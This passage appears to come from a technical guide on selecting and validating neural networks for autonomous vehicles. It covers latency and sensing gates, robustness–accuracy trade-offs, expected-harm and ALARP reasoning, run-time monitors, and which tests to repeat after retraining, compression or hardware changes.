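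1. Sensing gate. The team compares the sensors that each model needs with those on the vehicle. This takes only documents, and a model that needs a missing view is out.
2. Latency gate. The team checks that the model fits into the computer's memory, then measures the time from capturing the newest image to finishing the plan. The 95th percentile of this time must meet a deadline set in advance.
3. Probes. The team runs the remaining models on ten minutes of local recordings. It checks how steady their plans are and how they react to darker, compressed, cropped or blurrier images.
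4. Ranking. The team selects the model with the highest relevant benchmark score among those that passed, and keeps the runner-up as a challenger.
5. Monitored training. The team trains the selected model on local data, watches for any loss of robustness, and tests the result in closed loop, with the model's output driving the vehicle, before releasing it.

The researchers compared this procedure with choosing the model with the top benchmark score. They used four profiles, each pairing one camera or a full set with a deadline of 150 milliseconds or 1.2 seconds. In both 150-millisecond profiles, the top-scoring model failed the latency gate. With the full set of cameras, it outscored the best acceptable model by an average of 3.45 points out of 100, so the problem could not be seen from the scores. With one camera and 150 milliseconds, no model that uses images passed both gates. In the two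 slower profiles, TRIAGE and the benchmark led to the same choice.

More than two of the four models may miss the 1.2-second deadline, because the comparison counted only each model's computing time, measured in a laboratory. On the test vehicle, an electric van, DriveVA had the highest score and needed 0.95 seconds by that measure, but 1.58 seconds once the researchers included camera delays and image processing. It would therefore have missed the deadline too.

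The van's own front camera had a field of view of 24.7 degrees, while the models needed at least 64, so none of them passed the sensing gate until the researchers fitted wider cameras. They then drove five models on a 143-metre route with a right turn, at up to 4 metres per second and with a safety driver ready to take over:

| Model | Benchmark score | Computing time in the laboratory | Full delay on the van (95th percentile) | Latency gate (1.2 s) | Trips completed |
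|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 91.22 | 0.95 s | 1.580 s | Fail | 0 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.42 | 0.51 s | 1.204 s | Fail | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.30 | 0.49 s | 1.007 s | Pass | 4 of 5 |
| LTF | 84.14 | 0.07 s | 0.772 s | Pass | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | None | Not measured | 0.884 s | Pass | 5 of 5 |

The two models with the highest benchmark scores never finished a trip, while all three that passed the gates did well. This is strong evidence against choosing by benchmark score alone, but weaker evidence that delay caused the failures. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds, which cannot explain five failed trips. When the researchers delayed LTF's plans by an extra second, the plans were typically based on images 2.34 seconds old, yet LTF still completed all three trips. In an earlier test at lower speed, DriveVA's images were about as old, at 2.26 seconds. A rater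 who did not know which controller was running attributed four of DriveVA's seven takeovers in that test to bad plans and only one to an outdated command. LTF failed with two extra seconds of delay, so there is a limit, but on this route it is above the 1.2-second deadline.

The sensing gate has clearer support. With its two side views blacked out, LTF produced plans on a recorded drive that looked almost as good as before, but it drifted out of its lane on both trips.

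TRIAGE selected DriveVLA-W0, but its final acceptance test was lenient because a model had to complete only four of five trips. By the exact binomial method, a team that sees four successes in five trips can be 95% confident only that the completion rate is above about 34%. Five successes would raise that figure to 55%. The trial demonstrates the procedure well, but a team would need far more trips before letting the van drive without a safety driver.

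TRIAGE's gates concern sensing and latency, not robustness. The probes in stage 3 measure reactions to darker or compressed images, but they do not exclude a model for reacting strongly. Using a robustness requirement as a gate is therefore an extension of the method, which this trial did not test. The argument for gates does carry over. Huang and colleagues show that gating first is safer whenever

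The harm from a candidate network that fails the gate is greater than the harm from the best candidate that passes plus the harm from a ranking mistake among those that pass.

A robustness limit derived from a hazard should meet this condition, but a round figure chosen by habit may not. Unlike sensor fit, robustness can improve with training. It may therefore be worth retraining a network that fails the fog gate, but not one that needs a camera the system lacks.

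### Dropping dominated candidates

In the port example, E, F and G pass the gates. E is faster than F and detects more people in both kinds of weather, so F is not on the Pareto front. G detects more people than E in clear weather but fewer in fog, so both are on the front.

This step is safe only after the gates have removed the networks that fail a requirement. If the team had first compared detection rates alone, it would have eliminated D, E, F and G, because H beats them in both kinds of weather. That would have left H, which is too slow, and C, which fails in fog. The team would have had no acceptable candidate, even though three of its networks met every requirement.

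Being on the front also doesn't show that a candidate is good enough. *RAMS* (2026) compared ways of running small, medium and very small detectors on a vehicle's computer. One policy for switching between them detected 58.6% of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users in 13.7 milliseconds, and another detected 59.0% in 17.4 milliseconds. Neither beats the other on both measures, so both are on the front, but both miss about 41% of these road users.

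Dropping a dominated candidate could mean dropping the better one, because a lead may be due to chance. E's lead over F is only 5 encounters out of 5,000 in clear weather and 6 out of 1,000 in fog. But if F turned out to be slightly better, the team would lose little by choosing E, since both passed the gates. The team can keep F in reserve in case E fails its final test.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

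Researchers disagree about how general the conflict between accuracy and robustness is. If a more robust network were always less accurate, every front would slope like the line from G to E, and the designer would always have to give up some of one to gain more of the other. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations for a real conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can be incompatible for certain distributions of data. Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that help classify ordinary images but change under tiny perturbations. A network that ignores these features is harder to fool but has less information for classifying images.

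Bunzel's measurements show that, in practice, networks made robust to small, deliberate pixel changes still lose accuracy on clean images. That loss has shrunk substantially, though. In 2019, the robust ImageNet networks on the leaderboard averaged 62.6% accuracy on clean images, 25 points below the best ordinary network of the time. By 2024, they averaged 77.4% and the gap had fallen to under 14 points. Only one robust ImageNet network beat its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points, and even that margin may be overstated, because for some architectures Bunzel used results from an older training recipe as the ordinary baseline.

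Newer training methods do not always force a choice. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images, then raised the share of clean ones:

| Network | Share of clean images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack (8/255 per pixel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Lower | 92.08% | 43.45% |
| ResNet-18 | Higher | 92.77% | 44.85% |
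| WideResNet-28-10 | Lower | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Higher | 94.56% | 46.63% |

The change improved both figures for the smaller network, but for the larger network it improved one and worsened the other. Differences this small could also come from the random seed.

For fog, blur and noise, the evidence for an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness is much weaker. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that several training methods reduce this trade-off for random corruptions. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with corruptions, masks, changes of style and other perturbations that require no access to the model's internals. Models with ten times as many parameters had failure rates 13.4% lower on average, and ten times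 as much training data was associated with a reduction of 3.2%. The quality of the data and the training method mattered more than size. Larger networks also tend to be more accurate, so choosing a better network may improve both accuracy and robustness, though it may also lengthen the response time.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Making a given network resist worst-case pixel changes usually reduces its accuracy somewhat, but a different network can be better at both. The port truck's designer should therefore not assume that the more accurate candidate is the more fragile one. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) sensibly concludes that adversarial training should be reserved mainly for models with security applications.

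Simple arithmetic also shows why neither property is enough alone. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and noise flips right and wrong answers equally often. If A is its accuracy without noise and S is the share of decisions that survive the noise, its accuracy under noise is

A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S).

A network with A = 99% and S = 80% is right 79.4% of the time under noise, while one with 95% for both is right 90.5% of the time. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that robustness is harmful when accuracy is below 50%, because it preserves mistakes.

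### Choosing by expected harm

E and G both meet the requirements, so the designer needs another reason to prefer one. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, propose choosing the model with the lowest model risk, which is the expected impact of using it:

R(m) = Σ P(s) × P(o | s) × I(s, o), summed over all situations s and outputs o.

P(s) is the probability of a situation, P(o | s) is the probability that model m gives output o in it, and I is the resulting harm or cost, with benefits counted as negative. A model has no model risk if nobody acts on its output, so the designer has to work out which decision follows from each output.

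Their example is a network that looks for defects in X-ray images (radiographs) of welds. It distinguishes sound welds from those with cracks, porosity (gas pockets) or lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not reach all the way through the joint. These were its results on 246 test images:

| True state | Test images | Classified correctly | Mistaken for something else |
|---|---|---|---|
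| No anomaly | 77 | 72 | 4 for porosity, 1 for cracking |
| Cracking | 64 | 62 | 2 for no anomaly |
| Porosity | 45 | 37 | 7 for no anomaly, 1 for lack of penetration |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 60 | None |

The network classifies 94% of the images correctly, but that figure doesn't measure the cost of its mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues assume that an inspector charges £350 to examine one image, and that repairs cost £1,000 for a crack, £3,000 for lack of penetration and £500 for porosity. If a defect goes unrepaired, the weld may leak or rupture. The researchers model the cost of such a failure as a probability distribution with an average of about £97,500. They count the full cost for missing a lack of penetration, half for missing a crack and a tenth for missing porosity.

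The paper compares three ways of inspecting images. In the first, an inspector, assumed never to make a mistake, examines every image. In the second, the network decides alone, and a wrong diagnosis leads to two repairs. In the third, a hybrid approach, the network decides, but an inspector checks every image in which it reports a crack or lack of penetration.

The error rates come from the test results, with one imaginary case added for each combination of true and predicted state to allow for uncertainty. The network missed 2 of 64 cracks, so the estimated miss rate is (2 + 1) / (64 + 4), or 4.4%. Multiplied by half of £97,500, this gives about £2,150 per cracked weld. Repairs add about £1,000, which brings the total for the automated approach close to the published £3,156. The expected costs per image are:

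| True state | Inspector | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid approach is cheapest for sound welds, because the inspector prevents some needless repairs. It does worse than the network alone on cracks, because the inspector mostly confirms cracks the network has already found and never sees the ones it missed. The inspector alone is cheapest for every kind of defect.

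The best choice therefore depends on the proportion of welds that are sound. If all defects are cracks, the hybrid costs £306 less than the inspector on each sound weld and £2,091 more on each cracked one, so it is cheaper overall when more than 2,091 / (2,091 + 306), or 87.2%, of welds are sound. The threshold is 82.4% if all defects are porosity, and about 84.5% if the three kinds of defect are equally common. If all defects are lack of penetration, the network alone is cheapest when between about 82% and 87% of welds are sound.

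These thresholds are less certain than they look:

- The inspector's perfection is a strong assumption. An inspector who missed just under 4% of cracks would cost as much per cracked weld as the network does.
- The network missed none of the 60 images with lack of penetration, but the imaginary cases give it a miss rate of 1 in 64. This adds about £1,500, a third of the expected cost. With no misses in 60 tests, the true rate could be anything up to 4.9% at 95% confidence, which would add about £4,700.
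- The published inputs reproduce all the costs in the table to within a few pounds except those for porosity, where they give about £270 less for the network and £250 less for the hybrid. The lower figures would reduce the porosity threshold to about 79%.

The designer can use the same calculation to choose between E and G. If fog occurs 2% of the time and a miss is equally harmful in any weather, E misses 1.42% of people and G misses 1.15%, so G is the better choice. E becomes better only if a miss in fog does more than 13 times as much harm as one in clear weather. In a port with fog 10% of the time, that threshold falls to about 2.5 times. The designer can make this decision without exact estimates of harm if they have a defensible view of which side of the threshold the port is on.

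### As low as reasonably practicable

Model risk also indicates how much further testing is worth. More tests have value only if they could change the choice. Di Francesco and colleagues calculate how much knowing the network's true error rates before choosing how to inspect would save a project on average. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, the saving is at most £5,107. For sound welds it is zero, because the hybrid would remain the best choice.

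They use this figure to interpret the British safety law principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They consider model risk to be this low when further verification would cost more than it is worth.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for workplace safety, applies a stricter test. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a company may decline a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not just larger. In one example, eliminating the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant would prevent harm worth £9,283 over 25 years. Because the explosion could kill 20 people, HSE multiplies this figure by a disproportion factor of up to 10 and concludes that spending about £93,000 might be reasonable.

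By this standard, £5,107 is too low a ceiling for further testing of the weld network. If the whole amount were a safety benefit, a factor of 3 would raise the ceiling to about £15,300. The actual ceiling would be lower than that, because part of the saving comes from cheaper inspections and repairs, which HSE does not count as safety benefits.

HSE traces the principle to *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a case about securing the roof and sides of a mine road, where the court held that cost counts for less as the risk grows. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* states that the law rules out accepting a significantly cheaper option that protects people less well. A cost-benefit analysis also cannot justify an intolerable risk or make an ALARP case by itself. A designer in Britain should therefore not choose the network with the lowest total cost if a safer one is available at a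 cost that is not grossly disproportionate. For the same reason, the gates have to come first, so that a network that fails in fog is rejected even if its average costs are low.

### Choosing by the largest margin

Sometimes nobody can defend a figure for the harm, or for how often a condition occurs. The designer can then choose the candidate whose weakest result is furthest inside its requirement. A useful measure of margin is the permitted miss rate divided by the upper confidence limit of the network's own miss rate:

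| Network | Clear weather: permitted / upper limit | Fog: permitted / upper limit | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2% / 1.71% = 1.17 | 5% / 3.48% = 1.44 | 1.17 |
| G | 2% / 1.38% = 1.45 | 5% / 4.73% = 1.06 | 1.06 |

E wins by this rule, while G had the lower expected harm when fog was rare and all misses were equally harmful. The margin rule protects against an error in any single requirement and needs no estimates of harm or weather records. But it treats all requirements as equally important, and the margins depend on the number of tests as well as on the network. Ratios are a better measure of margin than percentage points, because halving the miss rate halves the number of people missed, whatever the starting rate. In percentage points, the smallest margins of E and G are both about 0.3, so the rule would not separate them.

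When the two rules disagree, as they do here, the designer should find out which assumption the choice depends on. For this port, the choice depends on how much worse a miss in fog would be. If that remains unclear, E is the more cautious choice because it has more room for error in the condition where the truck's other protections are weakest.

### Criteria for the port truck

The team should agree on these criteria in advance, with the limits on miss rates taken from the hazard analysis.

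| Criterion | Requirement | Evidence | Pass rule | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fit | The truck supplies every view the network needs | Specifications, checked on the truck | No view is missing | Reject the network, or add a sensor and repeat the checks |
| Response time | The result arrives before the deadline set by the stopping distance | Full delay on the truck's computer under working load | Upper confidence limit on the share of late results is within the limit | Use faster hardware or a smaller network |
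| Clear weather | Miss rate within its limit | Independent encounters | Upper confidence limit is within the limit | Reject or retrain |
| Each natural perturbation | Miss rate within its own limit at the stated strength | Real recordings from separate encounters, with a robustness curve past the boundary | Upper confidence limit is within the limit for every perturbation | Retrain, add a sensor or narrow the operational design domain |
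| Whole encounters | Missed people within the safety objective | Complete sequences, weighted by conditions of use | Upper confidence limit is within the objective | Change the confirmation rule or add independent protection |
| Deliberate attack, if credible | Failure rate within its limit for a stated attacker | Several attacks, strengthened until scores stop falling, and proofs where practical | Upper confidence limit is within the limit for the worst attack | Train against the attack or block the attacker's access |
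| Unreadable images | The truck stops when it cannot see | Blank and fully obscured images | It stops every time | Add a check on image quality |
| Comparison | No other passing candidate is at least as good on everything and better on something | Paired results with confidence intervals | The candidate is on the Pareto front | Keep it in reserve |
| Final choice | Lowest expected harm, or largest smallest margin | Frequencies, harms and a range of plausible values for each | The choice holds across the range | Test where the result could change the choice, or take the more cautious candidate |
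| Confirmation | All gates above | Fresh scenes that played no part in the choice | Same rules as above | Test the next candidate on new scenes |

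## Improving and retesting a network within the system

Suppose the port's team had tested only networks C, D and H, which all failed a gate. Each failure calls for a different response. D may need only a larger test. If it really detects 95.8% of people in fog, it would pass a fresh test with 5,000 encounters about 85% of the time. H has to run 1.7 times as fast, which takes faster hardware or a compressed version of the network. C has to detect more people in fog, or the team has to change the truck so that C's misses do less harm. The team has eight main options for C:

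| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | The network trains on perturbed copies of its images | Longer training, and the gain may not extend to other perturbations |
| Adversarial training | The network trains on adversarial examples | Lower accuracy on clean images |
| Certified training | Training keeps the bounds tight, so a verifier can prove more | Lower accuracy, and practical only for small networks |
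| Narrower operational design domain | The truck slows down or stops before conditions get too bad | Lost working time |
| Second sensor or second network | The truck gets another chance to notice a person | More equipment and more needless stops |
| Run-time monitor with a safe fallback | The truck stops when the network's output looks doubtful | Needless stops |
| Switching between networks | Each network works in the conditions that suit it | The team has to test every network and the switch |
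| No neural network | Rules or physical barriers replace the learned part | Possible only for some tasks |

### Retraining for the condition that failed

For natural perturbations, augmentation is usually the first thing to try. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested it in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a full-size car whose network steers directly from camera images. They added one artificially perturbed copy of each training image, roughly doubling the training set, and kept the originals so that the network would not forget normal conditions. They then drove the car with real mud on the windscreen, raindrops, low sun, wet roads and heavy cloud. The retrained network handled rain, glare and sensor artefacts better, and drove about as well as before in normal conditions. This is encouraging because artificial perturbations improved performance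 in real weather. But they ran each condition only three times, and three successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) measured the effect of removing augmented camera images from a driving model's training. Without them, the model committed 5.7 times as many infractions involving static objects in closed-loop simulation, but its path error on recorded data barely changed. A team that looked only at path error might have dropped the augmentation as useless.

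Augmenting the training data with simulated fog can also teach a network to handle the simulation but not real fog. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) warns that networks trained this way can overfit to particular types of corruption. The port's team should therefore train the network on one kind of simulated fog, then test it on another kind and finally on recordings of real fog.

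Adversarial training addresses a different hazard. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) notes that common techniques for handling shifts such as a change in brightness do not help against adversarial examples. Adversarial training is also unlikely to solve C's fog problem, given the results of Hesse and colleagues. Certified training could suit the truck's small braking network, but not its person detector.

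### Changing the system around the network

Narrowing the operational design domain requires no training. At the current limit of 100 metres' visibility, a person 40 metres away appears with a haze level of 0.70. Stopping the trucks when visibility falls to 150 metres would reduce this to 0.55. If the trucks instead drove slowly enough in fog that they only needed to detect people at 20 metres, the haze level would be 0.45, the same as if visibility doubled. Driving slowly loses less working time than stopping, but both options depend on a working visibility sensor.

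A second sensor helps only if it detects people the first one misses. C misses 9% of people in fog. Suppose a laser scanner misses 6%, and the truck stops if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, the truck misses about 0.5% of people. If the scanner fails only where the camera also fails, the truck misses 6%, which still exceeds its limit of 5%. The team therefore has to measure how often both fail in the same encounter. It also cannot assume that a laser scanner works well in fog. When Lambertenghi and colleagues added simulated fog to the data of a laser-based driving system, the car crashed at all three fog strengths. Adding a second network to the same camera leads to even more shared failures, because mud on the lens affects both networks.

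Combining the sensors' data before the decision raises another problem, because naive fusion can degrade a good measurement when the other sensor becomes unreliable (*RACF*, 2026). The tests in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) are a useful model for checking this. They repeat every route with the camera corrupted, with the laser scanner corrupted, and with both corrupted.

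A run-time monitor checks each input or output while the system is running. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) describes two kinds. One estimates how uncertain the network is, so that the system can ignore doubtful answers. The other looks for inputs unlike the training data. The paper recommends using both, because uncertainty estimates are unreliable on unusual inputs.

The gate determines how good the monitor must be. The upper confidence limit on C's miss rate in fog is 10.6%, and the permitted rate is 5%, so the monitor has to stop the truck in at least 53% of the encounters that C misses. It also has to raise few false alarms. At ten results per second, a monitor that raises a false alarm on one image in 1,000 would stop the truck every 100 seconds. Braking all the time would prevent the truck from hitting anyone, so *Correcting Learning-based Perception for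 Safety* (2026) rules out "always brake" as a trivial solution and specifies that corrections should interfere as little as possible.

Such layers can produce large measured gains. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes run-time software that works with existing driving models. On a simulated test of unusual situations, it raised one model's success rate from 64% to 89%. On a set of routes where that model already scored 97.63 out of 100, it added only 0.28 points. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) reports that a retrained output stage and a new decision layer together more than halved the number of scenes with an incident, out of 3,625. Because this result combines both changes, it does not show how much the decision layer contributes.

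If two candidate networks' robustness curves cross, as some did in *DeepCert*, the truck could switch from one network to the other as fog thickens. Small errors in measuring the fog do little harm, because both networks perform about equally well near the crossing. Large errors could make the truck use the wrong network, so the team should also test the switch with a faulty fog reading.

Some systems also adjust the network's parameters while driving. In tests of six driving models in heavy simulated fog, the method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reversed 57.6% of the loss in path accuracy but only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. In snow, the figures were 26.0% and 19.9%. This method is hard to defend in a safety-critical system at present because most of the added collisions remain and the network changes after the team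 has tested it.

The last option is to do without a neural network. *Guarded Latent TransFuser* notes that a rule-based planner remains competitive with learned ones in one widely used driving simulation. Rules are well suited to planning a path from known positions, but not to finding people in camera images. A port could still avoid having to find people, for example by fencing the trucks' lanes.

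### Fine-tuning can undo what a network could do

Most of these remedies, like later updates, change the network or the way it runs, so the old measurements describe a version that is no longer in use. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) carries the greatest risk. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated updates to a released driving planner, which turns the positions of nearby road users into a path for the vehicle. They fine-tuned two planners on seven groups of driving situations, one after another, and compared each result with the released version.

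For one of them, PlanTF, the path error on recorded data improved in 6 of 12 training runs, but the closed-loop driving score fell in all 12. Two release checks based on path error would each have approved six runs, and seven runs would have passed at least one check. All seven drove worse in simulation than the released version, although the drop was clearly larger than sampling error in only three.

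Later training changed 40% of PlanTF's outcomes on situations it had learned earlier in the sequence, but the pass rate hardly moved because 116 passes became failures and 117 failures became passes. Some of this change is chance, since two training runs that differed only in their seed disagreed on 7% to 23% of scenarios. A team should therefore list the cases that the old version passed and the new one fails, and compare the count with what a change of seed alone produces.

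The other planner, Diffusion Planner, scored much lower after training on one group. With one fine-tuning method, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.32 when that group came last. When 512 stored examples from each earlier group were mixed in, the score was 0.83. If the port's team fine-tunes C on foggy images, it should keep clear images in the training set and repeat the clear-weather tests.

### Conversion, compilation and new hardware

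Developers often move a finished network to different software before it reaches the vehicle. In *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment* (2022), Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues tested how much this matters. They ran four well-known image classifiers on 5,500 images, varying the software framework, the compiler settings and the device, which ranged from a server to a mobile-class board.

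Converting the network ResNet101 from PyTorch, a popular training framework, to TFLite, a framework for small devices, changed its answer on 37% of images. The original was about 82% accurate on the standard benchmark. If that accuracy holds for these images, at most 18% of its answers were already wrong, so the conversion must have turned correct answers into wrong ones on at least 19% of the images. The study also reports a 57% difference between a converted MobileNetV2 and the official TFLite version, but the two may have had different parameters before conversion, so conversion may not explain the whole difference.

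Compiler optimisation changed no answers, even at a level that lets the compiler break the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic. Small rounding differences are therefore unlikely to have caused the 37%, and an error in the conversion is more plausible. A designer can find such errors with little effort by running the same images through both versions and investigating every changed decision.

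The compiler did change the networks' speed. The highest optimisation level made them 17% to 54% faster on a laptop, but it made one network take 81% longer on the mobile board. A slowdown of that size would raise network E's response time from 150 to 272 milliseconds, well past the truck's limit. The team therefore has to measure speed on the truck's own computer. It also has to include the camera's delay, which made one model too slow for its deadline in TRIAGE's trial on the van.

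Later work by Szász and colleagues (2025) and Murray (2026) showed that proofs are more sensitive to rounding. A proof therefore needs to be repeated, or given an added margin for rounding, when the number format changes.

### Fewer bits and memory faults

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, often 8 instead of 32. Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance*, applied both to a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. They built three versions, each with a different activation function, which is the function a network applies between layers. ReLU's output has no upper limit. The sigmoid squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1, and the hard sigmoid does the same with straight lines.

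They scored the versions by the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, as a percentage of the two areas combined. The weighted score counts rare classes more heavily:

| | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score, original | 88.5 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Weighted score, pruned and 8-bit | 88.4 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Class "others", original | 78.1 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
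| Class "others", pruned and 8-bit | 77.4 | 65.7 | 70.0 |
| Parameters left, of 31.1 million | 0.32 million | 1.38 million | 1.47 million |

The compressed ReLU network lost almost nothing, although it kept only about 1% of its parameters. The compressed sigmoid network lost 3.8 points overall and almost 11 on the class "others". Compression can therefore change which candidate is best, and the loss can fall mainly on one class. The team should compare the candidates in the form that will run on the truck before choosing one.

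The bounded activation functions have an advantage when background radiation flips a bit in memory. In a 32-bit number, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. ReLU can pass such a value on to the next layer, but a sigmoid caps it at 1. In an 8-bit weight, a flip can change the value by at most half the range. The researchers flipped 1,550 bits in each set of parameters and counted the pixels whose label changed. The bounded versions had lower error rates than the ReLU version, both before compression and after pruning and quantisation. Pruning alone made all three versions more fragile, and the most robust version changed from the hard sigmoid to the sigmoid.

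The ReLU version may still be the better choice. The compressed sigmoid version has 4.3 times as many parameters, so radiation will hit it about 4.3 times as often. It is more robust only if each hit does less than a quarter as much damage. It also ran far more slowly, because the accelerator chip could not compute the sigmoid and the main processor had to do it instead. Error-correcting memory may be better protection than a less accurate network.

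### Does a more robust network make the truck safer?

Safety engineers can object that safety is a property of the whole system, so whether a network does better or worse on perturbed images may not affect the number of accidents.

Good evidence supports the objection. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studied attacks that hide stop signs from a detector. The strongest attack made the detector fail in 71% of cases, yet the simulated car stopped at the sign in every run. The detector still worked well at close range, and the tracking software kept a record of the sign. *SoK* (2022), a review of security research on automated driving, found that 74.6% of the works it covered had tested only the component.

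A change that disturbs the network more can also do less harm to the system. In the road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, simulated raindrops disturbed the steering network considerably on recorded images, but the car still finished its route with the raindrops at their highest strength. It collided under a filter that disturbed the network only an eighth as much. With the laser-based system, one way of thinning out the data removed 26% of detections and did no visible harm, while another removed 3% and led to collisions at two of three strengths. Most strengths were tested only once, so chance may explain some of these reversals, but probably not all.

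*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several causes of the disagreement. The most important is that recorded data shows only the situations a human driver got into. A network that drifts to the left soon sees views that no recording contains, and its next mistake starts from that position. Recorded traffic also cannot react to the vehicle.

### When recorded data and closed-loop tests agree

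Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, ran three steering networks through the same 90 simulated scenarios in both ways. A network failed the offline test, on a fixed sequence of images, if its average steering error was at least 2.5 degrees. It failed the closed-loop test if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. Adding up the three networks gives:

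| | Failed in closed loop | Passed in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Failed offline | 74 | 2 |
| Passed offline | 150 | 44 |

The closed-loop test confirmed 74 of 76 offline failures, and the two exceptions were close to the limit on short roads. But the offline test missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop failures. Both results partly reflect how often the networks failed overall, which was in 83% of all closed-loop tests. The failure rate was 97% after an offline failure and still 77% after an offline pass, so failing offline was a useful warning but passing was almost no evidence of safety.

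Part of the gap comes from averaging. A network that steers perfectly for 58 seconds and is 20 degrees off for two has an average error of 0.67 degrees, although those two seconds can put the car off the road. An offline test that counts dangerous errors should therefore predict closed-loop driving better than one that averages all errors, and newer results support this. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for recent driving models. Path error on recorded data had no significant rank correlation with the closed-loop score, while a score built from collisions, leaving the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90. With only eight models, the true value could be from about 0.5 to 0.98. The clearest exception was a model that ranked third offline and fifth in closed loop. The researchers attribute this to its caution,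 because the closed-loop test penalises slow driving, which might not be a fault in a port truck.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found that scores from an intermediate, two-stage test correlated strongly with closed-loop results, while path error had almost no correlation with them. In *ContinualDrive*, tests on recorded data exposed every run in which Diffusion Planner collapsed, but could not show whether an updated PlanTF was better than the released one. Offline and closed-loop tests thus agree most on large failures and when the offline score counts the events that matter to the system, and least on small differences between decent candidates.

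### Component tests to reject, system tests to confirm

These results suggest dividing the work between tests of the network alone and tests of the whole system. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) likens the first kind to unit tests in ordinary software, which engineers use to find inadequate parts before assembling them. Such tests are fast enough to cover every candidate and every perturbation. A graphics processor can classify millions of images in a day, while each of Ul Haq and colleagues' simulated scenarios took up to 20 or 30 minutes. At half an hour each, the 30,000 failure-free tests needed to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take one computer 625 days.

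Closed-loop tests then show whether the remaining networks work in the truck. Practitioners quoted in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) say these tests mostly happen in simulation before any road test, because physical tests are expensive. The port's team could start with simulated encounters, replay recordings on the truck's computer to check the timing, and finish by testing the truck with dummies on a closed part of the site.

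The division works only if the component test measures something the system needs. A component test that limits average path error could reject a good planner. In one *ContinualDrive* run, an update made the predicted paths worse on 48 scenarios but clearly improved the driving. The truck's fog limit is a more reliable criterion because the team derived it from the hazard and the confirmation rule.

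If closed-loop tests reverse the ranking of two networks that both passed the gates, the team should follow the closed-loop result, provided the difference is larger than chance would explain. The team should not readmit a network that failed a gate just because it later survived a few dozen simulated encounters. The tracking software may have compensated for the network's errors, and that protection can disappear with the next software update or fail against an attacker who plans for it. In the stop-sign study, designing attacks with the whole vehicle in mind raised the rate of violations by about 70 percentage points.

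### What to retest after a change

The team should agree on what triggers a retest before the truck enters service. If several changes happen at once, the team needs to run the tests for all of them.

| Change | Tests on the network | Tests in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | All gates, including conditions the training did not target, and a list of newly failed cases | Full closed-loop set, compared with the released version |
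| Pruning or fewer bits per number | All gates, class by class, and any proofs | Response time, simulated memory faults and a closed-loop sample |
| Conversion to another framework | The same images through both versions, with every changed decision explained | Response time on the truck |
| New compiler or optimisation setting | The same images through both versions | Response time on the truck under full load |
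| New processor or memory | The same images on both machines, and any proofs that depend on the arithmetic | Full delay from camera to brakes, simulated memory faults and a closed-loop sample |
| New camera, lens or mounting position | All natural perturbations, on new recordings | Full closed-loop set on the truck |
| New tracker, threshold or confirmation rule | Recalculated miss-rate limits, then the gates | Whole encounters and the full closed-loop set |
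| New monitor, fallback or switching rule | Missed and false alarms, and each network in its own range of conditions | Closed-loop runs across the switching point, including faulty sensor readings |
| New site or wider operational design domain | Gates for the new conditions, with new frequencies | Closed-loop runs at the site |
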